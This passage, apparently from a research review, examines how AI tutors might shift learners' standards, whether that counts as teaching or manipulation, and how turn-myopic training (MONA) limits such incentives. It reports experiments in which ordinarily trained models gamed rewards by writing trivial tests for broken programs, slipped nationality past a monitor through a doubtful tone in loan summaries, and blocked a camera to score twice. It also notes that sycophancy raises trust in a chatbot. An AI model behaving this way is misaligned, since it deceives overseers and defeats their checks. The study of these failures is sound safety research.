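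A shift in how people rate can also make a system trained on their ratings appear to improve. Zhang and colleagues used the first set of ratings to tune an AI evaluator, which then picked the AI ideas for the second occasion. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the score for the unchanged human-written idea rose by more than that. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the human-written idea, the 0.29-point gain became a 0.16-point loss, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A little under half of the AI ideas had appeared on both occasions, and excluding them led to the same conclusion.

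Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain from tuning disappeared once they corrected for drift, which is a little too strong. Each person rated only one repeated idea, and those ratings were noisy, so the average change on that idea has a standard error of about 0.28 points, about as large as the 0.29-point gain itself. The corrected result has a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which is consistent with either no effect or the full gain. Without the repeated idea, though, the researchers might have credited the tuning with the whole rise. A developer who sees approvals go up after updating a tutor could make the same mistake.

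One of the study's smaller analyses comes close to the tutoring question. Because the ideas appeared in random order, the researchers could test whether reading better or worse ideas earlier in the same sitting changed how people rated the human-written idea. They found no significant effect, which suggests that a few good or bad examples do little to change the next judgment. But each person read at most six other ideas first, and the researchers could not rule out a slower effect, in which the AI ideas from the first occasion changed what people expected on the second.

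Averaging many raters' scores reduces noise only if their errors go in different directions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings collected for training language models and found that inconsistency biased the ratings in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the average rating moved by more than 13 points out of 100, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that people often make up a preference when asked for one. A student may do the same when she rates her first explanation of conditional probability. Her later ratings could then differ from that first rating because she has formed a standard, or because she has made up another answer.

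### Learning from an AI's judgments

The clearest experiments on whether an AI can change people's later judgments involve faces and moving dots. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad than happy, but the first 50 people called 53% of them sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it exaggerated the bias, classifying 65% of the sets as sad.

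Fifty new people then did the task with this program as a partner. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and had a chance to change theirs. The percentages below count only their first answers, which they could not have copied from the program. These people had called 49.9% of the sets sad when working alone. With the program, they called 56.3% sad on average and 61.4% by the last block of trials.

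Glickman and Sharot also varied the source of the partner's answers and what they told participants about it, with 50 people in each group.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Sets they called sad, first block to last |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | It was an AI | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| The AI | It was a person | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | It was an AI | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | It was a person | 51.5% on average, with no clear trend |

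People learned most from a biased AI that they knew was an AI. They learned nothing measurable from human partners, whose answers were less biased, unless they believed those partners were an AI, so the label alone seems to have made some difference. If the same holds for tutoring, students may adopt an AI tutor's ideas about good explanations more readily than a classmate's.

In terms of the probability example, these people may have lowered their pass mark for calling a set of faces sad. They may also have started to see the faces as sadder, or have learned that "sad" was usually the right answer. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI is rational for someone who believes it is better at the task. The bias also built up slowly. The first block had about 50 trials, which is more than the number of turns in most tutoring conversations. People called only 50.7% of the sets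 in that block sad, so there was hardly any effect. But a judgment about faces takes a moment, while an explanation can take minutes to read and can include arguments for its own approach, so the number of rounds may be a poor guide to how fast a student's standard could change.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 trials each. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. This suggests that asking students whether their standards have changed is an unreliable way to detect drift.

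In these two experiments, the AI told people its verdict on the things they were judging, but a tutor seldom tells a student whether to approve of its explanation. A third experiment is more like tutoring because people saw only examples. Glickman and Sharot showed 100 people six faces of different races and sexes and asked them to choose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Some then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had drawn white men 85% of the time, while others looked at abstract patterns. Only those who had seen the AI's pictures became more likely to choose the white man. Examples can evidently shift people's judgments without a verdict attached. But the pictures shifted a belief about who does a certain job, and the student learning probability could change many of her beliefs without changing her idea of a good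 explanation.

Flattery might also raise approval by increasing trust. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises 2026 work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic replies increased people's trust in a chatbot and their preference for it. A student who trusts and likes her tutor would probably approve of more of its explanations. She might also stop asking herself whether she could solve a similar problem alone. That would be drift, but measures of trust or preference can't show whether it has happened.

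### Weeks with a chatbot or a tutor

People often rate a chatbot more highly the longer they use it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised language models, participants in every condition found the chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. The rise therefore can't have depended on any one way of personalising the chatbot. People may have become easier to please, but they could equally have learned what to ask for.

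In *PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational agent that offers emotional support, participants' average rating of the agent's helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. When asked, three participants connected their changing evaluations to changes in themselves. One had come to want practical suggestions more, another had become more accepting of familiar kinds of response, and a third couldn't tell whether the system had got better or she had got better at using it.

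The first of these sounds like a change in the weight of a criterion, and the second like a lower pass mark. These accounts are the closest this literature comes to users of a conversational AI noticing their own standards drift. But they come from only three people, who spent two weeks with an agent that was adapting to them, and other ratings, including those for warmth and for how well the agent understood people, showed no reliable trend. One participant also shared less with the agent after getting the same advice repeatedly, so a run of similar analogies might make the probability student stricter about analogies instead of fonder of them.

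Studies of AI tutoring mostly haven't measured whether explanations change learners' later judgments. Northcutt and colleagues collected 16,224 judgments of teaching materials on eight fixed criteria, but these came from expert reviewers, who compared lesson plans without knowing which AI tutor had written them. Similar data from learners would be an excellent resource for studying their standards. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which Google's LearnLM model drafted messages for human tutors to check. Students who had this help got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students whose tutors worked without AI. The researchers surveyed 27 students, but only after the trial, so the answers can't show whether the students' standards changed. One of the human tutors reported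 becoming disappointed by sessions without the AI's suggestions. The tutor may have formed a new standard for a day's work, since tutors valued how much more they could do with the AI, but this is little evidence about the effect of explanations.

Students adapt to a tutor. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes more than 40 experiments in five months on a platform for school pupils. Whenever the developers made the tutor less willing to give answers away, some pupils soon found new ways to get them, and part of the improvement disappeared. These pupils changed their tactics, but they seem to have wanted the same thing from the tutor as before.

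*Explain Your Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring learners' judgments over time, although its AI was an examiner. Students rated the AI examination before and after taking it for a third exercise, when most had already been through one. Their ratings changed clearly on five of eight questions, including whether the examiner asked the right things and whether the grade reflected their understanding. Their ratings did not clearly change on whether the feedback was accurate, whether it helped them learn, or whether the dialogue deepened their understanding. Students who had become more lenient in general would probably have given higher ratings on all eight. The uneven pattern fits better with students having learned more about what the examination was like.

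## When changing a learner's standards is teaching and when it is manipulation

A good mathematics teacher changes her students' standards on purpose, so a ban on all drift would rule out a large part of education. Many beginners, for example, accept a rule once it has worked a few times. A tutor could show one of them the formula *n*² + *n* + 41, which gives a prime number when *n* is any whole number from 0 to 39. When *n* is 40, it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. After seeing this, the student may stop approving of explanations that only check examples and start demanding proofs. This drift in her standards would make her a better mathematician.

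Other changes look less welcome. Suppose a tutor gives every explanation a surprising twist, and the student comes to enjoy the "aha" moment so much that she disapproves of explanations without one. Or suppose a tutor is right so often that the student stops caring whether she could check its answers, and approves of whatever it writes. This deference looks like a loss, even if nobody intended it. Learning to enjoy "aha" moments is harder to judge, since they can draw a student into mathematics or give her little more than the feeling of understanding. Several tests might separate good changes from bad ones, but each can give the wrong result in at least one of these cases.

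### Asking the student

One test is whether the student would have wanted the change beforehand, but this test can favor a worse change over a better one. The student who trusts examples may well say no to proofs, the best of the three changes, because by her standards they are extra work for an answer she already has. She might happily agree to enjoy mathematics more and, if she is busy, even to stop checking the tutor's answers, which is the worst of the three.

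In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2017) explains that a student's existing standards are a poor guide because students go to college partly to find out what is worth wanting, whereas an ideal consumer knows what she wants before she enters the shop. Callard also thinks it disrespectful to treat adult students as children, for whom somebody else decides what is good. She sees them as *aspirants*, people who work towards valuing something that they can so far appreciate only in part. Callard herself began a doctorate in classics without being able to say exactly what she hoped to get from it, and started to see its value only after a great deal of translation. She calls the reason behind such a pursuit a *proleptic reason*. According to *Proleptic Reasons*, someone with such a reason knows that her appreciation of a thing is defective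 and feels the need to improve it.

On this view, the student needs some sense that there is more to see, and the change has to be her own work, but she doesn't have to approve of the finished standard in advance. Callard's best teacher used to listen to her answers and then reply, "Another sentence." This helped Callard hold herself to standards she was just beginning to recognise as her own. A tutor could similarly ask the student why she thinks the formula always gives primes, and let her find the exception. The student who defers has left that work to the tutor, and the one who loves twists seems to have picked up her taste without trying to.

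However, Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, so her account can't show that proof is a better aspiration than surprise. Her account also fits adults best. She accepts that other people may direct a young child's education, which would give the teacher of Yackel and Cobb's seven-year-olds more freedom to shape their standards than a college tutor has. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book on aspiration, argues that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. If that is fair, the pleasure of an "aha" moment may be a more ordinary way into mathematics than Callard allows.

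The student could instead judge the change afterwards. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed this test for *nudges*, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steered would judge themselves better off. All three students would probably say they were better off, though the one who defers to the tutor might consult it before answering. The full version of the test imagines that people have all the relevant evidence and unlimited time to think. That might reveal that a tutor had hidden its mistakes, but it helps less when the tutor has changed what the student values.

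Philosophers discuss this problem as *transformative experience*, L. A. Paul's term for experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change a person's values. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, recognised that his test runs into difficulty when a nudge produces the preferences by which people later judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. An hour of tutoring matters much less, but a student can likewise be equally pleased with a tutor who taught her to demand proofs and one who taught her to expect twists.

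Paul suggests that someone can rationally choose a transformative experience to find out what new preferences she will have. As Rushton presents Paul's view in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, living with changed preferences is a kind of revelation even when it reduces well-being. Callard objects that the same reason would support having a child and emigrating. It would equally support becoming stricter about proof and devoted to a tutor.

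Asking the student both before and after the change can still fail, though it seems safer than asking only once. Pettigrew (2022) shows this in *Nudging for changing selves* with the example of a man who values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If the man becomes a parent, he will value the two lives at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, but becoming a parent leaves him valuing his own life far less. A student might likewise want to become stricter and later be glad that she had, yet hardly ever enjoy an explanation again.

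Pettigrew's remedy is to average the values of a person's earlier and later selves. If the earlier self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 99 and remaining childless still scores 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. But a very enthusiastic later self can dominate the average. In another of his examples, someone values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and the nudge is legitimate. The earlier self would need about 97% of the weight to make it illegitimate. In the same way, the values of a student who had become devoted to her tutor could outweigh those of her earlier self. Pettigrew would let her ignore a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, but she would hardly find deference to a tutor abhorrent.

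### Looking at what changed her mind

A change might count as teaching if it came through reasons the student could examine and reject. Callard, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, similarly says that a change is a person's own work when she makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons. The student who now demands proofs can multiply 41 by 41 herself and see why the result undermines her old standard. The twists gave the other student no reason to think a good explanation must be surprising.

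This test may be too strict about "aha" moments, since people often come to value a subject by enjoying it, well before they can justify valuing it. It may also be too lenient about deference. If a student has checked fifty of the tutor's answers and all were right, she has good evidence that checking the next one would waste her time. But once she stops checking, she no longer examines the reasons for anything the tutor teaches her next.

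A tutor can also mislead a student with reasons that are all true. A comment on *How much can value learning be disentangled*, an essay on whether manipulation can be defined, gives a mathematical example that applies to tutoring. Suppose a student believes that derivations will help her solve nine out of ten new problems and that analogies will help with eight, when the true figures are six and four. The tutor shows her accurate results for derivations and says nothing about analogies. She correctly lowers her estimate for derivations to six, still believes that analogies will help with eight, and switches to analogies. Her beliefs are more accurate than before, but she now prefers the less helpful kind of explanation. The commenter would call this manipulation if the tutor did it on purpose.

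Another option is to compare the student's standards with those she would have had without the tutor. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that a system influences a person's preferences if it makes them develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This is a reasonable definition of influence but a poor test of whether the influence is bad. Without the tutor, the first student might have trusted examples for years, so her demand for proof counts as influence. If another student would otherwise have deferred to a confident video presenter, her deference to the tutor might not count as influence.

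Developers could penalise a tutor for shifting preferences, but the penalty would discourage it from mentioning the case where *n* is 40. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having no incentive to change people's preferences and having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Turn-myopic training aims for the first, since it doesn't reward the tutor for keeping the student's standard where it was. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* likewise argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, which would mean that a tutor can also fail a student by leaving her standards alone.

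A more demanding comparison is with what the student would conclude given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. She would probably come to demand proofs and reject blind deference. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, considers this idea worth exploring, but questions whether such reflection would reach a definite result and whether people would be happy with it. Nobody can run an experiment to settle either question.

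Performance without the tutor is much easier to measure. A researcher could give each student new problems to solve alone, including some with patterns that hold for many cases before failing. The student who demands proofs should do better than before, and the one who defers should struggle. The third student's scores may fall if her love of surprises has made her skip routine work, or rise if she now spends her evenings on puzzles. Of these tests, this one probably comes closest to the right verdicts.

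Whether a new standard improves a student's scores depends heavily on the problems, though. In a timed exam with only routine questions, a student who insists on proving every rule may do worse than one who trusts examples. Somebody has to decide which problems matter, and that choice favours some standards over others. Good scores also don't show that the tutor changed the student fairly, since the tutor might have shamed her into demanding proofs. A student who expects always to have the tutor may also ask why she needs to manage without it, as people ask why they need long division when they have calculators.

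Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose in *Constructive Alignment* that people's preferences should develop coherently, with a good basis in evidence, with their reflective endorsement and within limits that guard against manipulation. Requiring a change to meet all these conditions would catch more bad changes than any single condition, but it would also block more good ones. The conditions also don't settle what a tutor should do if a student, after careful reflection, endorses a standard that makes her worse at mathematics.

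### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues make ideas like these precise enough to use as training objectives. They treat everything that affects a person's evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, as a state that can change from turn to turn. Each state has its own reward function. If *R*₀ is the score by the standard that the student has at the start, and *R*₁ the score by the standard she has after one turn, then the objective that they call *real-time reward* is to maximise:

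*R*₀(first explanation) + *R*₁(second explanation) + *R*₂(third explanation) + …

Their other notions of alignment mostly differ in which standard they use for scoring. To see what difference this makes, suppose that a single analogy permanently makes the probability student give ease more weight. As in the earlier example, her score for derivations falls from 7.0 to 5.5 and her score for analogies rises from 5.4 to 7.2. Derivations don't change her standard. The conversation lasts twenty turns. Without the tutor, she would keep her original standard and read a textbook that scores 6 by either standard.

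| Notion of alignment | Standard that scores each explanation | What the tutor should send |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she has on that turn | Analogies |
| Final reward | The one she has at the end | Analogies |
| Initial reward | The one she had at the start | Derivations |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had by then without the tutor | Derivations |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one she has on that turn, provided the tutor doesn't alter how her standards develop | Derivations |
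| Myopic reward | The one she has now, ignoring later turns | Derivations |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every standard she could come to have | A mixture |

Real-time reward corresponds to full-conversation training with a discount factor of 1. Twenty derivations earn 140 points, while twenty analogies earn 142.2 (5.4 for the first and 7.2 for each of the other nineteen), so the system gains by changing her standard. Under final reward, it would gain even in a one-turn conversation, because the analogy would get 7.2 from the standard it had just produced. Carroll and colleagues think final reward gives a system even more licence to influence people than real-time reward does. They compare final reward to ordinary RLHF, in which people judge a model's outputs after reading them.

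Under myopic reward, which corresponds to turn-myopic training, the tutor sends a derivation on the first turn because it scores higher than an analogy. The learner's standard stays the same, so the tutor makes the same choice on every later turn. Initial reward, natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward also protect her from the analogies.

These four notions look much worse if the same numbers describe a different situation. Suppose the explanations that score 7.0 at the start only check examples, and those that score 5.4 are proofs. The student dislikes proofs until she reads a good one, which permanently changes her mind. Now the same four notions keep her on examples for all twenty turns, while real-time reward and final reward give her proofs. Carroll and colleagues point out that the formal structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective. A tutor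 therefore can't separate these two cases with any rule based only on the student's scores and how they change.

Relying on the student's first standard can also lock her into it. If she is content with analogies at first, a tutor that maximises initial reward will keep giving them, even if she later wants derivations. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. But the same objective can also drive someone away from their first standard. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, but he will hate the life once he has it.

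Under privileged reward, a designer could choose a mathematician's standard and let the tutor teach students to demand proofs. This choice may be easier to defend in education than in many other settings, since a mathematics department makes a similar one when it sets a syllabus. The designer still has to defend it, and a student who only wants to pass a statistics course may reasonably object.

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to avoid choosing between standards. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which means that the tutor must rate at least as highly as no tutor by every standard the student could come to have. From the policies that pass, the designer picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other policy can do better by one standard without doing worse by another. In the example, the tutor could send from 8 to 14 derivations and fill the remaining turns with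 analogies. If the textbook deserved a 6.5, no mixture would beat it by both standards, and the tutor would have to stay silent. Even when the tutor can speak, a student who ought to be learning to demand proofs gets a compromise between proofs and examples.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They don't think developers should therefore avoid all influence, which may be the main purpose of an educational assistant. People generally manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a person's changing preferences, and Carroll and colleagues hope AI systems can too.

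### Whether anyone can draw the line

Some writers doubt that explanation and manipulation can be fully separated. *How much can value learning be disentangled* points out that a sincere explainer simplifies, omits details and emphasises whatever will help the listener understand. A skilled manipulator does the same, and may say nothing false. The essay suggests that they differ only in whether the listener ends up understanding better. But rewarding an AI for producing that understanding means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, which the reward was supposed to avoid. The essay accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation, so developers can still ban some practices.

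*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation is confused. People feel manipulated when they trace a decision to somebody else's will instead of their own, which treats their own will as uncaused even though parents, teachers and circumstances have shaped everything they want. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like the result and "manipulation" when they don't. For the most important uses, the essay rejects an AI that offers information without aiming at any particular conclusion, because to explain something difficult, an AI has to notice where people are confused and look for ways to set them straight. The same seems true of tutoring, since a tutor that didn't try to affect what the student ended up thinking would be a bad tutor.

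These are serious objections to a general definition, but they don't prove that one is impossible. One commenter on *How much can value learning be disentangled* replies that the essay shows only that simple definitions fail. Another replies that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. He or she also thinks it may be easier to specify what counts as explaining something than to list every improper way of changing someone's mind, just as a computer is usually safer if it runs only approved programs. A further reply is that the judgment will still depend partly on values, since some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination.

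In mathematics, people share more of the relevant values. Mathematicians agree that a pattern that has held in forty cases still needs a proof, and few teachers would defend lessons that left a student unable to recognise a wrong answer without asking the tutor. Mathematicians and teachers would probably disagree, though, about the student who has learned to love surprising twists.

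## What turn-by-turn training removes and what it leaves

Turn-myopic training doesn't reward the tutor for the later effects of any change in a student's standard, so nobody has to decide which changes are good. But the tutor's explanations can still change that standard, and training will sometimes favour the explanations that do.

### The term that disappears

On each turn of a three-turn conversation, the student is in some state *s*, which covers everything that affects her reaction, including the conversation so far, what she knows and the standard she applies. The tutor writes an explanation *a*, and she gives it a rating *r*. The tutor's policy π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it writes *a* to a student in state *s*, and ∇log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to adjust the tutor model's weights to make *a* more likely in that state. A policy-gradient update multiplies each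 turn's direction by a score and adds the results.

In full-conversation training with a discount factor of 1, one conversation contributes:

∇log π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃) + ∇log π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × (*r*₂ + *r*₃) + ∇log π(*a*₃ | *s*₃) × *r*₃

In turn-myopic training, the same conversation contributes:

∇log π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × *r*₁ + ∇log π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × *r*₂ + ∇log π(*a*₃ | *s*₃) × *r*₃

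The second sum lacks ∇log π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × (*r*₂ + *r*₃) and ∇log π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × *r*₃. With these terms, training would credit an opening analogy for making the student easier to please later.

The model's weights affect total approval in two ways. They affect what the tutor writes to a student in a given state, and they affect which states students reach through the tutor's earlier explanations. The full-conversation gradient includes both effects, while the turn-myopic gradient includes only the first and treats the student's state on turn two as if the tutor's first explanation had not influenced it.

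Farquhar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about incentives. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains a system one step at a time, but an overseer can add to each step's reward an estimate of how useful the step will be later. They diagram each training method with arrows from every action and state to whatever it directly affects. A system has a *control incentive* on something if a chain of arrows runs from its current action, through that thing, to a reward that the training counts.

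Their Theorem 3.1 compares the system's control incentives under the two methods when it chooses an action. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the system has a control incentive on the current state and reward and on every later state and reward. With MONA, it has one only on the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval. The proof follows from the diagrams. Ordinary training counts every later reward, and a chain of arrows leads from the action to each of them through the states in between. MONA doesn't count later rewards for this action, so no chain through a later state leads to anything the training counts.

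The arrow from the action to the next state is still there, however, so an explanation can still change the student's later states.

Under the theorem, the system also still has an incentive to influence the current state. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the system could make a human rater think an action will turn out well. A student rates an explanation after reading it, so her state when she rates it includes any effect the explanation has just had on her standard.

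### A student with two criteria

Suppose a student judges explanations only by how vivid and how rigorous they are. Her rating is a weighted sum of the two, with a weight of *w* on vividness and 1 − *w* on rigour. A vivid analogy scores 0.9 for vividness and 0.3 for rigour, and a derivation scores 0.4 and 0.8. Each analogy she reads raises *w* by 0.3, up to a maximum of 1, while a derivation leaves it unchanged. These numbers are illustrative.

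| Weight on vividness (*w*) | Her rating of an analogy | Her rating of a derivation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

If she starts at 0.4, three derivations earn 0.64 each, or 1.92 in total. Three analogies earn 0.54, 0.72 and 0.90, or 2.16 in total. No mixture earns more, so full-conversation training favours analogies throughout. By her starting standard, the three analogies would earn only 1.62.

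The first analogy lowers the tutor's reward by 0.10 on turn one but raises it on later turns. The tutor needs at least three turns to come out ahead, because over two turns derivations win by 1.28 to 1.26. The tutor doesn't need to be very far-sighted. Even with a discount factor of 0.5, three analogies slightly outscore three derivations, 1.125 to 1.12.

If a turn-myopic tutor knows the learner's standard, that standard never starts to drift. The tutor gives her the derivation every time, because it scores 0.64 against 0.54 for the alternative and her weight stays at 0.4.

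A far-sighted tutor can be trained to the same result by subtracting from each rating the highest rating that any explanation could get on the next turn (and nothing on the last turn) before adding up the ratings over the conversation. Giving the analogy first would then score 0.54 − 0.72 = −0.18 on that turn, while giving the derivation would score 0.64 − 0.64 = 0. In effect, turn-myopic training penalizes the tutor for leaving the student easier to please. The penalty applies whatever the reason, so a tutor that taught her some notation, which made every later explanation clearer to her, would get no more credit for that than for lowering her standards.

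Now suppose her weight on vividness starts at 0.6. At turn one she would rate an analogy 0.66 and a derivation 0.56, so the turn-myopic tutor gives her the analogy. Her weight on vividness rises to 0.9 and then to 1. By turn three she rates an analogy 0.90 and would rate a derivation 0.40. She has stopped caring about rigour altogether, even though the training never rewarded the tutor for making her care less about it. A tutor trained on full conversations would have chosen the same three analogies, so the two methods don't differ for this student. The dividing line is a starting weight of 0.5, where she rates the two kinds of explanation equally.

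Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They say that a system may find the first part of a long-term exploit "by accident" because it also scores well in the short term, so they cannot prove that myopic training rules such exploits out. They consider this very unlikely in the real world, where strategies that look good and turn out badly are hard to find without planning. Lindner told Filan that the preparatory steps of an exploit usually look strange to a human rater, who will therefore mark them down even without understanding their purpose.

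That is plausible for tampering with a sensor, but much less so for teaching. An everyday analogy doesn't look strange, and many good teachers would open with one. The vividness that wins the student's approval may also change her priorities, so a tutor wouldn't need luck to find an explanation that does both.

The two-criteria model also assumes that the tutor knows *w*. A real tutor sees only text, and very little of it at the start of a conversation. Suppose half the students start at *w* = 0.4 and half at 0.7, and the tutor can't tell them apart. Analogies get an average rating of 0.63 on turn one and derivations get 0.58, so turn-myopic training teaches the tutor to open with an analogy for everyone. The students who began at 0.4 then move to 0.7, whereas a tutor that knew their standard would have left it unchanged.

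So far, the student has rated each explanation by the standard she had before reading it. If the analogy changes her standard while she reads, she will rate it by the new one. A student whose standard moves from 0.4 to 0.7 before she rates the analogy gives it 0.72, which is higher than the derivation's 0.64. Turn-myopic training then rewards the drift on the turn where it happens. A tutor might encourage the drift by first saying that the main thing is to get a picture of the problem.

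The room for this depends on the length of a turn. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A tutoring turn may be a two-line hint or a page that argues for a way of looking at the subject and then illustrates it.

### The test-writing experiment

In MONA's programming experiment, easy tests had the same role as the first analogy does for the student who starts at 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues used 1,149 short problems, 649 of them for training. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each problem, and a fixed copy of the model rated each test, giving 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was.

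In the second step, the model's program could earn up to 1 point for passing those tests. Longer programs lost points, typically between 0.2 and 1, so brevity could matter about as much as passing. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program, so under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's reward for a set of tests depended mainly on the score its program could then earn with them in the next step.

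Gemini was already good at problems like these. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution.

At first the model's programs contained obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem called for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, the programs had improved under both methods, but the two versions of the model had begun to write different tests. For a problem that required capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a string, the version trained the ordinary way tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA version also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

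By about 500 steps, ordinary training had produced much worse behavior. Asked to sort a list of numbers, the model wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary model ended up repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

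The researchers ran each method ten times. Models trained with either method tried out easy tests during training. MONA succeeded even though its models found this trick, because it gave them no extra reward for using it.

The AI rater probably preferred thorough tests, as Lindner mentioned to Filan. That preference had the same effect as the derivation's 0.10 advantage when *w* is 0.4. A small advantage was enough once the later reward no longer outweighed it. But Lindner's team didn't try a rater that cared only about correctness, or one that slightly preferred easy tests. The second would be the closest match to a student who starts at 0.6.

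MONA also left a way to cheat within the second step, because a program can list the inputs in the tests along with the expected answers. The model sometimes did this, and the researchers relied on the penalty for length to discourage it.

### Loan applications and a blocked camera

Another MONA experiment involved a hidden message. Gemini summarised a loan application and then, seeing only its summary, accepted or rejected the applicant. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that the label was "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one. Comparing the applicant's income with their expenses gave the right label only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. Each decision scored 1 point if it matched the label and -1 if it didn't, so a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

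With ordinary training, the model beat that limit without alerting the monitor. It learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone. For example, it would point out that the application didn't include a credit history, though none of the applications did. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the model's score fell sharply, so nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA version scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change made no difference to its score.

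Under MONA, the second step still gains from any clue the first step happens to leave. Filan asked why the summaries didn't contain accidental traces of nationality for the model to pick up. Lindner guessed that they probably did, and that with stronger training the model might have learned to use them.

Turn-myopic training would likewise teach a tutor to exploit a standard that has already drifted. When *w* is 0.7, an analogy scores 0.72 and a derivation 0.52, whether the tutor raised *w*, a previous teacher did, or the student always judged that way. The training gives the tutor no reason to start the drift in a student whose *w* is 0.4, or to stop it once it has started.

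To study longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a game called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a small grid gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. For MONA, the researchers computed the best way to play a version of the game in which a second box loses the agent a point. They then scored each move by how well it set the agent up to play that way.

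*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from data that the original team released. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, it never cheated and played as intended 99.9% of the time. The figures come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how myopic the agent was in this game. The further ahead it optimised, the more often it blocked the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to optimise further ahead to play well. But even when they added a lot of random noise to the approval, they found a horizon at which the agent did the task without cheating.

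MONA training also removed the habit of cheating from an agent that always cheated at the start. This is encouraging, but it depended on an approval signal that favoured the intended moves. A student who has come to love analogies would give the tutor no comparable signal to stop using them.

Someone building a real system won't have a perfect player to copy, so Heath then based approval on two simple classifiers trained on sample moves. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended play, and the other the chance that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time.

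The zero is weak evidence of safety because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. With more training, it might have learned either to play properly or to block the camera.

Heath's classifiers were also trained on examples of cheating. To train one for a tutor, someone would have to label the explanations that make students' standards worse, and people disagree about which changes are for the worse.

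### When a turn's score already contains later turns

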